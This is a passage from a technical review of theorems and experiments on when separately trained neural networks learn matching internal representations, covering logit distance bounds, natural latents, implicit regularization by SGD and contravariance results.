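The embeddings don't change with $\rho$, and no linear map relates them. A and C are opposite each other in the first network but at right angles in the second, and a linear map would keep them opposite. Permuting more classes makes the embeddings even further from linearly related. In the version Nielsen and colleagues simulated, the divergence fell from 0.8866 at length 3 to 0.0001 at length 18, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

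This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probabilities still differ. For an input of class A, the first network assigns B $e^{\rho}$ times the probability of C, and the second does the reverse. The proof relies on these ratios, which move further apart as $\rho$ grows. But the divergence weights each ratio by the probability of the output, and B and C quickly lose almost all of theirs as $\rho$ grows. Likewise, modular addition networks with different frequencies give the right answer nearly all the probability but rank the wrong answers differently.

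It follows that if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two networks can get arbitrarily close to zero training error and still have linearly unrelated representations. Text usually allows more than one continuation, which limits how much the representations can differ. But most tokens are implausible in most contexts, and the divergence depends little on how a model ranks them.

### Image classifiers and wider networks

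Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds, with a two-dimensional last layer so that they could plot it. Each class formed a cluster. Automobiles and trucks were neighbors in all ten networks, as were cats and dogs, but airplanes and birds were neighbors in only five. In one pair of networks, trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first and between automobiles and horses in the second. The two networks had almost equal test errors (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

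This pair is only in part a natural case of Nielsen and colleagues' construction, although they present it as one. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, nearly as large as their test errors, so their predictions were not close. The pair shows that equally good networks can differ inside, which is a weaker point. Permutations are also unusually damaging in two dimensions, because ten clusters around a circle must have an order. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and swapping two of them is then a reflection, which is a linear map.

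A second experiment tested the effect of network width. The networks had three hidden layers and classified points in a plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 seeds at each width from 16 to 256 units and kept the networks with more than 90% accuracy. As the networks got wider, their predictions became closer and less variable by a new measure of distance, and their representations became more similar.

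The new measure compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. Its main term is

$$\max_y\ \operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_y} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right],$$

where $\operatorname{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation across inputs and $\psi_y$ is the standard deviation of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. An unlikely output therefore counts as much as a likely one. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. In the simulated construction, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the divergence vanished.

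The guarantee is weak because it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the guarantee didn't apply even there. The width experiment is more encouraging than the bound, though it used simple data and two-dimensional representations.

### Matching logits

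Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this measure with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the two networks' logits, after shifting each network's logits to average zero. If $\mu$ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary, then

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \geq 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu}.$$

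In the four-class example, the logit distance is $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$, so it rises from 4.2 to 14.1 while the divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005.

A small divergence does limit the logit distance if no output ever has a probability below some floor $\tau$. In that case,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \leq \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

But the floor can't be higher than one divided by the number of outputs. For 50,000 tokens, the factor multiplying the divergence is therefore at least 23 million, so the divergence would have to be extremely small for the bound to be informative. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound's dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved much.

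They also compared the two measures as training goals in distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Some students minimized the divergence from the teacher's predictions, and others minimized the difference in logits:

| Data | Student's goal | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Divergence | 99.9% | 0.580 |
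| Synthetic, 7 classes | Squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | 0.763 |

On a third dataset, of bird pictures, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as the color of the crest. Linear probes could barely find these attributes in students trained on divergence, with accuracy slightly above the 3% expected from guessing, but did much better in students trained on logits. An explanation of one model may therefore not carry over to a smaller copy.

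However, this isn't a clean test of the theory. On the synthetic data and the bird pictures, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. The students trained to minimize it had evidently not finished learning, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the training rather than from what the divergence doesn't measure.

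### Recovering the true latent variables

A perfect linear match between two networks shows that their representations are similar, but not that either one separates the variables that generated the data, since both could mix those variables in the same way. Suppose the data come from independent latent variables $z$ through an unknown function, $x = G(z)$, and a learner sees only $x$. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on just one of these variables. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from $x$ alone, without assumptions about the data or the learner.

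The reason is easiest to see with two independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. Define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new variables are also independent Gaussians of variance 1. A function that first undoes the mixing and then applies $G$ produces the same data from them, so no amount of data can be evidence for $z$ over $z'$, even though each new variable depends on both old ones. The same trick works for other continuous distributions if we convert each variable to a Gaussian, mix them, and convert the results back.

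Nonlinear independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture, avoids this problem by using another observed variable, such as the time of each recording. The latent variables must be independent at any given time, and their distributions must change over time. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of $z_1$ rises to 4 in the afternoon. The mixed variables $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ then have a covariance of $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$ in the afternoon, so they are no longer independent and the learner can reject them. Ruling out every nonlinear mixture requires more variation of this kind.

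According to Roeder and colleagues, Hyvärinen and colleagues proved in 2018 that a classifier trained on a contrastive task can recover the latent variables up to a linear map and a constant shift. The proof requires that the observations determine the latent variables and that the classifier can approximate any function. Khemakhem and colleagues later gave conditions under which only the scale of each coordinate remains unknown.

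Ordinary classification can also recover latent variables if the classes have the right shape. Suppose $z$ is a vector of length 1, the input determines it, and the inputs of class $y$ gather around a direction $v_y$ with a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, v_y\cdot z)$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly they gather. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, v_y\cdot z)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\kappa\, v_{y'}\cdot z)}.$$

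This has the same form as the network's own probabilities, with $z$ in place of $f(x)$ and $\kappa v_y$ in place of $g(y)$, so we can treat the true latent variables as the second network in the theorem. If the class directions are diverse, any network of the right width that predicts the classes perfectly must satisfy $f(x) = Az$.

The same argument works for contrastive learning if the latent vectors are spread evenly over the sphere and the latent vector $\tilde z$ of an input's true partner has a density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z)$. The probability that a candidate is the true partner is then proportional to the same exponential.

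The result depends mostly on these assumptions. If the classes were instead Gaussian clusters with different spreads, the log-ratios would contain squares of the latent variables, and the last layer would have to represent those too. The matrix $A$ also leaves the individual variables mixed, so separating them requires a further constraint. The guarantees hold for exact probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that they may fail for networks whose training error is only close to the minimum.

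### Natural latents

All of these results depend on how the network computes its probabilities. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that applies to any kind of learner, however it computes them. This theorem is the most developed mathematical support for the convergence part of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable of their own, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Two conditions matter:

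- Mediation: once we know the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so you can learn it from either one, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

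If Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then Bob's determines Alice's. Mediation means that the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda_B$. Redundancy means that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, so given $\Lambda_B$ it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so fixing $\Lambda_B$ also fixes $\Lambda_A$. If both latents are natural, the same argument shows that Alice's also determines Bob's, so each learner can translate the other's latent into its own.

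Alice can't get this guarantee with a weaker condition. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of $X_2$, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The approximate version measures errors in bits. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observables. Then

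$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B)$ is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can compute from either observable with the same result, and that makes the observables independent once we know it. Two coins that land the same way 90% of the time have no such quantity. All four combinations of heads and tails occur, so only a constant always comes out the same from both coins, and a constant doesn't explain their correlation. If we use the first coin's result as the latent, someone who sees only the second coin still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, almost half of the original uncertainty.

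### Flipping a coin of unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell work out an example with a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. $X_1$ is a batch of 1,000 flips and $X_2$ is another 1,000. Suppose Bob's latent is the exact bias. It mediates perfectly between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. Alice's latent is whether most flips in the first batch came up heads.

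The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, unless the bias is close to 0.5. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in doubt over about 0.06 of the range, where its uncertainty is up to 1 bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. But the majority isn't natural. If we know only that most flips were heads, the bias could be 0.6 or 0.9, so a high count in one batch still predicts a high count in the other.

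The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to be approximately natural. But no finite number of flips determines a real number exactly, so Alice has to round it. If she uses ten equal intervals, her latent has 3.3 bits of entropy, and by a rough estimate one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, as the log-odds of heads or the full list of flips in the first batch would, it leaves at most about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

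But rounding also discards information that the batches share. Given only the interval, they still have about 1 bit in common. Finer intervals reduce this error but increase the uncertainty about which interval the bias is in. More flips don't remove the trade-off, because the batches then agree on more decimal places of the bias. Both errors do become small relative to the total information about the bias.

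### What this implies for trained networks

Although the theorem is stated in terms of learners, it applies directly to networks. Suppose a network receives $X_1$ and gives the correct probabilities for $X_2$. If all the information from $X_1$ passes through some layer, the predictions depend on $X_1$ only through that layer, so its activations mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Any natural latent must therefore be a function of those activations.

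But it is also a function of the raw input $X_1$, so the guarantee concerns only what information is present, not how the network encodes it. The function could be too complicated for any probe to find, and the network might not use the latent in any recognizable form. The theorem for the last layer is stronger in this respect because it guarantees a linear map.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents anyway, because they are the smallest variables that mediate. This is a plausible expectation about learning, but it isn't part of the proof. They also assume that the learners make identical predictions about the observables and agree on how to divide the world into parts. They report no experiments on networks. For concepts such as trees or other people, someone would first have to identify the observables and measure the two errors.

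## What stochastic gradient training adds

Networks that make the same predictions can have very different earlier layers. In a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices without ReLUs, the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of a layer's outputs, so every lowest-error solution belongs to an infinite family of equally good ones. Even if one member of the family places inputs at the same relative distances as another network, almost none of the others will. If separately trained linear networks agree on distances, the agreement must come from how training leads to some of these solutions over others.

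### The penalty hidden in the step size

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it doesn't exactly follow the slope of the error. Suppose the error is $\theta^2/2$ and the step size $\eta$ is 0.2. One step moves $\theta$ to $0.8\,\theta$. Gradient flow, an idealized version with infinitely small steps, would move it to $0.819\,\theta$ over the same stretch of training. It follows the real steps more closely if it minimizes a slightly different function,

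$$\ell + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the original error. Here the new function is $0.55\,\theta^2$, and gradient flow leads to $0.803\,\theta$.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) build on earlier derivations of this correction. For SGD, they average the squared gradient norm over the random batches and treat it as a penalty that SGD implicitly adds. At a lowest-error solution, the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, so with full batches the penalty would be zero for all these solutions and wouldn't distinguish between them. The gradient on a single batch is usually not zero, because the labels contain noise that the network can't predict. But if a network fits every training example exactly, the penalty is zero even with random batches.

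A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave some evidence of the penalty. When Ziyin and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the gradient norm rose, as it would if the larger learning rate had been keeping it small. Weight decay may have contributed, since ResNets normalize their activations, which makes the gradients grow as the weights shrink.

### Why the layers match

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) worked out which lowest-error solutions have the smallest penalty in deep linear networks. Each of two networks receives its own version of the data, $Zx$ instead of $x$, where $Z$ can be any invertible matrix. This crudely models seeing the same things through different kinds of data. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network. Both networks learn the same labels, $y = Vx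 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $x$.

According to the theorem, any two hidden layers in the solutions with the smallest penalty are the same except for rotation and overall scale. This holds within one network or between two, even if the networks differ in depth and width, as long as the layers are wide enough to carry the target map $V$.

The proof uses the same freedom to rescale weights that makes most solutions disagree. If we multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by $c$ and divide the weights out of it by $c$, the output stays the same, but the gradient for the incoming weights is divided by $c$ and the gradient for the outgoing weights is multiplied by $c$. If the average squared norms of these gradients were $a$ and $b$ before rescaling, they contribute $a/c^2 + bc^2$ to the penalty afterward. This sum has a single minimum, at $c^4 = a/b$, where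 the two contributions are equal.

Repeating the argument for every way of mixing the units gives a condition on the whole layer. Let $H$ be the linear map from $x$ to the hidden layer and $G$ the map from there to the output. Then

$$GH = V, \qquad H\,\Sigma_x H^\top \propto G^\top \Sigma_\varepsilon\, G,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ are the covariances of the data and the noise. The equation on the left means that the network computes the target. The one on the right means that the activations and the error signals sent back through the layer have the same covariance, up to scale. Together they determine $H$ up to rotation and scale. Neither contains $Z$, the fixed matrices, the depth of the network or the position of the layer.

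### An example with two coordinates

Suppose $x$ has two independent coordinates of variance 1, and the network should reproduce both, so the target is (1, 1). A plain network receives the coordinates as they are, with input scalings (1, 1). A stretched network receives the second coordinate multiplied by 4, so its scalings are (1, 4). Both have two layers and keep the coordinates separate. If the hidden layer carries $h_1x_1$ and $h_2x_2$, the next layer must multiply these by $1/h_1$ and $1/h_2$. With equal noise on both labels, the gradient penalty is proportional to

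$$2\,(h_1^2 + h_2^2) + N\left(\frac{1}{h_1^2} + \frac{1}{h_2^2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the total variance of the network's input, 2 for the plain network and 17 for the stretched one. The minimum is at $h_1^4 = h_2^4 = N/2$. The stretching changes only $N$, which affects both coordinates equally.

Minimizing the weight norm gives a different result. The incoming weights are $h_j/z_j$, where $z_j$ is the input scaling, so the sum of squared weights is smallest when $h_j^2 = z_j$.

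| What the solution minimizes | Hidden coefficients, plain | Hidden coefficients, stretched | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | (1, 1) | (1.71, 1.71) | 1 |
| Squared weight norm | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.86 |

### What breaks the match

Ziyin and Chuang describe several conditions under which the result fails:

- Weight decay: it favors a low weight norm, which depends on how each network's input is scaled.
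- Gradient flow: with infinitely small steps, $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1} - W_i W_i^\top$ never changes during training, so the weights keep a permanent trace of their starting values.
- Transformed labels: if we stretch the second label by 4 instead of the second input, the hidden coefficients become proportional to (1, 4).
- Different information: each network's input may contain features that the other's lacks and that help predict the labels.
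- Incomplete training: a network may get stuck at a saddle point, where it has learned only some directions of the target.
- Sharp solutions: the error around a matching solution may curve so steeply that SGD can't settle there with its step size.
- Input-dependent residuals: the proof requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input.

Language models violate the last condition, because some contexts allow only one plausible next word and others allow hundreds. The exception for labels matters more for the Platonic hypothesis, because the theorem allows different inputs but requires the same labels, and Huh and colleagues compared models with different training targets, such as classifying photographs and predicting text. Ziyin and colleagues call their version of the theorem a direct proof of the hypothesis, which is too strong. The theorem does identify a possible cause of convergence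 that Huh and colleagues didn't propose. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so neither the number of tasks nor the network's capacity explains which one training reaches.

The theorem also concerns the minimizers of an approximate error function in a linear model, not the path that SGD takes. Ziyin and Chuang suggest that a proof of convergence may be possible but don't give one. Even if SGD approaches these solutions, it may do so slowly. The penalty and each step are both proportional to $\eta$, so the drift per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, and halving the learning rate would require about four times as many steps. Mutlu's digit classifiers, which learned the same tasks in different orders, still differed after 50,000 updates of common training.

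The theorem also implies that all hidden layers match, so the layers between the first and the last only rotate the representation and add nothing useful. This is clearly wrong for ordinary deep networks. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes for the board became more accurate from the first layer to the sixth.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, with 128 units in each hidden layer. One network received the original digits, and the other received the digits multiplied by a random matrix. They compared layers using an uncentered version of CKA and report that every hidden layer of one network came to match every hidden layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. The hidden layers matched the input much less well, so they weren't merely preserving it.

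However, these networks were trained with Adam, whose step size varies between weights, while the theorem assumes the same step size for all weights. A smaller experiment used both SGD and Adam. Two-layer networks learned to imitate another network on random data, and one network in each pair again received a transformed input. The match didn't depend on batch size and disappeared under strong weight decay with both optimizers. In the SGD runs without weight decay, the match improved as the gradient norm fell and was less closely related to the error. These results fit the theory well, but the networks were very small.

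The evidence from vision transformers is much weaker. Ziyin and colleagues compared pretrained models of different sizes and found clearly positive CKA between their layers, especially the later ones. But they used only 300 images and no shuffled baseline, so chance may account for much of the score. The models were also trained to recognize similar photographs, which could make their layers similar even if SGD had no effect.

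### Noise in the weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe all the lowest-error solutions of two-layer linear networks, however a network reaches them. They distinguish four types, by what else the solution minimizes:

| Solution type | What it minimizes besides the error | Do the data fix the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
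| Least-squares | The size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and outgoing weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights | Yes |

The first two types allow almost any hidden representation. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and its representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. Braun and colleagues also changed a ReLU network trained on MNIST so that its activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

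They then asked what would favor the more constrained types. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights depends on the separate layers. If $X$ holds the training inputs, such noise raises the average error by an amount that, with suitably scaled noise, is proportional to

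$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2.$$

Only solutions with minimum representation norm make this as small as possible.

This result helps explain the theorem of Ziyin and Chuang. If we add independent noise of equal variance to every weight in the two-coordinate example, the extra error is proportional to $2(h_1^2 + h_2^2) + N(1/h_1^2 + 1/h_2^2)$, which is exactly the gradient penalty. The extra error and the gradient penalty are proportional whenever the label noise is equal and independent across outputs. SGD constantly perturbs the weights, and the penalty favors solutions whose error increases least as a result.

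Braun and colleagues also found that how well linear regression predicted one network's representations from another's depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence of a shared function. Conversely, two networks that compute the same function can differ in how similarly they represent a given pair of inputs. This can happen even when both solutions are of a constrained type, if one minimizes representation norm and the other minimizes weight norm.

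### Small starting weights

A network trained by gradient flow keeps a trace of its starting weights, which is small if those weights are small. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) studies gradient flow in nonlinear networks using two inputs whose representations are close enough that the network is approximately linear around them. The paper assumes that a large, flexible network can adjust this linear approximation freely. The architecture then matters only through two effective learning rates, $1/\tau_h$ for the layers before the representation and $1/\tau_y$ for those after it.

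After fitting these two constants, they could reproduce the training curves of 20-layer networks with different connections and activation functions on a dataset of two points. For a zero and a one from MNIST, trained along with the rest of the digits, the match was only qualitative. If the starting weights are small, the theory predicts a final distance $\lVert dh\rVert$ between the representations of

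$$\lVert dh\rVert^2 = \sqrt{\tau_y/\tau_h}\;\lVert x_2 - x_1\rVert\,\lVert y_2 - y_1\rVert.$$

The distance thus depends on the inputs and the correct outputs, or on the inputs and the random starting weights if those weights are large.

In the two-coordinate example, two inputs that differ by 1 in the second coordinate are 1 apart when they reach the plain network and 4 apart when they reach the stretched network. The correct outputs are 1 apart for both networks. With equal learning rates, the squared distance between the inputs' representations is 1 in the plain network and 4 in the stretched one, as in the solutions with minimum weight norm. Small starting weights can therefore give different architectures matching representations if they receive the data in the same form, but not if one receives it rescaled.

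### Two runs on the same data

The effect of weight decay also depends on what we compare. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues analyzed a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. In one dimension, an encoder that multiplies the input by $e$ needs a decoder that multiplies by $1/e$. Gradient flow preserves the starting difference $\lambda$ between the squares of the two weights, so

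$$e^2 - \frac{1}{e^2} = \lambda, \qquad e^2 = \frac{\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4}}{2}.$$

A balanced start ($\lambda = 0$) gives $e^2 = 1$, while $\lambda = 3$ gives $e^2 = 3.3$. With several dimensions, each run stretches its representation differently. More data doesn't remove this difference, but weight decay does, because it favors the balanced solution in every run.

Shi and colleagues tested this on simulated autoencoders. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size met their criteria for matching distances, CKA or neighbor sets. With weight decay or small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples. This doesn't contradict Ziyin and Chuang, because both runs of the autoencoder receive the data in the same form, so weight decay leads them to the same solution. In the two-coordinate example, weight decay leads to different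 solutions because the inputs have different scales.

The theory was less successful for image networks with a nine-coordinate linear bottleneck, which Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small pictures. They predicted that runs without weight decay wouldn't reliably agree on neighbor sets, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs did. They also predicted that when training with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, small starting weights would work about as well as weight decay, but the small weights worked less well.

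Momentum also created a larger imbalance between the two layers of the bottleneck than gradient flow did, which made the distances vary more between runs. We would expect the opposite if finite steps generally erased the differences between runs. These networks don't satisfy the assumptions of Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, but they are closer to ordinary practice than a deep linear network is.

### Two contrastive objectives

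Shi and colleagues' other theorem concerns networks with different objectives. They used a simplified world with a finite number of inputs, in which the probability that two inputs occur together depends on how similar they are. One learner minimizes InfoNCE, a common contrastive objective that trains the learner to pick out an input's true partner. The other minimizes a spectral objective, which uses squared similarities. With enough data, and if all inputs are balanced in a certain sense, the first learner recovers the true squared distances $D$ and the second learns

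$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ controls how strongly similarity affects the pairing. For $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances stays the same, so the learners agree on all neighbor sets, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

Exact agreement on the order of distances takes an enormous amount of data. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs with up to 268 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. In networks trained on 500,000 CIFAR-5m images, the main prediction failed. All 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even on neighbor sets. A curve that preserved the order of distances explained only 15% of the discrepancy left by a straight line, whereas in the theorem it would explain all of it.

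### Adaptive optimizers with weight decay

Developers usually train large models with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If every weight has its own fixed step size $\eta_j$ and gradient $g_j$, Ziyin and colleagues' penalty becomes $\frac{1}{4}\sum_j \eta_j g_j^2$. Under Adam, that is roughly a sum of gradient sizes rather than of their squares. In the two-coordinate example, it is proportional to

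$$2\,(h_1 + h_2) + (z_1 + z_2)\left(\frac{1}{h_1} + \frac{1}{h_2}\right),$$

which is again lowest when the hidden coefficients are equal. This may be why the MNIST networks matched even though they trained with Adam. But the calculation is rough, because Adam's step sizes change during training. They also depend on the axes of individual weights, so rotating the hidden layer changes the penalty, and the original proof no longer applies.

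Weight decay works against this penalty when the inputs differ. For plain SGD, we can add both penalties in the example and find the minimum. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay, $B$ the batch size and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise, the stretched network ends up with

$$\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)^4 = \frac{2 + r}{2 + r/16}, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma B}{\eta\,\sigma^2}.$$

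The ratio $h_2/h_1$ is 1 without weight decay, 1.17 at $r = 2$, 1.61 at $r = 20$, and close to 2 for very large $r$. A match with the plain network is thus more likely with a high learning rate and less likely with strong weight decay or large batches. AdamW may balance these effects differently, since it shrinks the weights separately from the adaptive step.

For large models, these theories give more reason to expect agreement between runs on the same data than between models trained on different kinds of data. In the autoencoder, weight decay favors agreement under any optimizer that reaches a minimum of the combined objective. But with differently scaled inputs, the same weight decay works against agreement. Researchers could test this in language models by training pairs of small transformers with AdamW on the same text, passing one model's input vectors through a fixed invertible matrix,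 and varying the learning rate and weight decay separately.

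## What hard tasks and minimal networks force

Training can favor some solutions over others, but a sufficiently hard task might have few solutions to begin with. Cao and Yamins proposed this in 2024 as the contravariance principle, the idea that among networks of a given size, harder tasks can be done in fewer ways, so any two solutions should be more alike. They wanted to explain why networks that perform better at recognizing images or sounds, or at predicting text, also tend to match recordings of brain activity better, although nobody trained them to resemble a brain.

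### Better models and brain scans

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, looked for this pattern in 630 models. They used a version of CKA to compare the models' layers with 180 brain regions, using scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The 594 vision models received the same photographs, and the 36 language models received a caption for each one. Among language models, the match with the brain correlated at 0.89 with a combined score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. Among vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet.

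Model size explains part of this. A poster on the same study, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, gives correlations of 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for size. Many of the language models belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The people in the scanner saw only pictures, not text. The version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* presented at the ICML 2026 conference therefore describes the language results as a match in the meaning of scenes, not in how brains and models process language.

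The match also appeared early in training. In the Pythia language models, it leveled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests were only beginning to reach half their final values. The 2025 version suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward good performance. The 2026 version calls them an early correlate of learning. The timing supports only this weaker claim, since a model may learn which scenes are alike before it learns the harder skills that the tests measure.

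*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied task difficulty directly. Recurrent networks trained from different seeds developed more similar activity on harder tasks, even though their weights differed more.

### Why a kink reveals the units

Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks. Let $z_\ell$ list the sums that the units of layer $\ell$ compute before applying the ReLU. Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift, turns A's sums into B's for every input without losing information:

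$$z_\ell^B = T z_\ell^A + a.$$

They are strongly aligned if the units also match one-to-one, so that the activation of each unit in B is a multiple of its partner's in A. Strong alignment rules out the free mixing that turned network A into network C in the first section, which weak alignment allows.

The first theorem is about used axes. A unit's axis is used if some inputs make its sum positive and others make it negative, and if the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is always positive acts as a linear unit, and one whose sum is always negative always outputs zero. In both cases, the network could compute the same function without that ReLU.

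If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers, every used axis in the first of these layers must have a partner in the other network. For example, suppose A's units carry $z_1$ and $z_2$, while B's carry $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The two are weakly aligned before the ReLU. If we hold $z_2$ at 1 and raise $z_1$ from −0.5 to 0.5, the output of A's first unit stays at 0 until $z_1$ reaches 0 and then rises, so its graph has a kink. Neither of B's units crosses zero, because $z_1 + 1$ stays positive and $z_1 - 1$ stays negative, so everything B's next layer computes is a straight line over this range. No affine map can turn a kinked line into a straight one without discarding the kink, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer.

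The general proof follows the same steps. When $z_j$ crosses zero, the slope of A's next layer jumps by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weights. An affine map that loses no information turns a nonzero jump into another, so B's next layer must have a kink at the same place. B has kinks only where one of its own units crosses zero, so one of B's units must be zero wherever A's unit is, and two affine functions with the same zeros are multiples of each other. The proof assumes that activations vary continuously, because a function defined only on a finite list of inputs has no kinks.

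### How many units have to match

Let $m$ be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same general architecture can reach a given error, and let $d$ be the width of the layer in network A. Any solution with that error uses at least $m$ axes, and every used axis has a partner, so

$$\text{share of matched axes} \geq \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the task requires 48 axes and the layer has 64 units, at least 48 units (75%) must match. If the layer has 256 units, the guaranteed share falls to about 19%, because the other 208 may be unused.

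Task difficulty enters the theorem only through $m$. The theorem assumes weak alignment at both layers rather than deriving it from the task, so it doesn't prove that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate alignment. If $\omega$ is the combined alignment error at the two layers, the guarantee becomes

$$\frac{m}{d} - \frac{\omega^2}{\kappa^2 d},$$

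where $\kappa$ depends on the networks being compared and on how closely two axes must agree to count as a match. In the example with 64 units, an error of $4\kappa$ takes 16 axes off the guarantee and leaves 32, or 50%. But Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated $\kappa$ for any real architecture, so nobody can yet apply the bound to a trained pair.

### From the last layer backward

A second set of theorems, which they call zippering, starts from weak alignment at the last layer alone. The sums in that layer are

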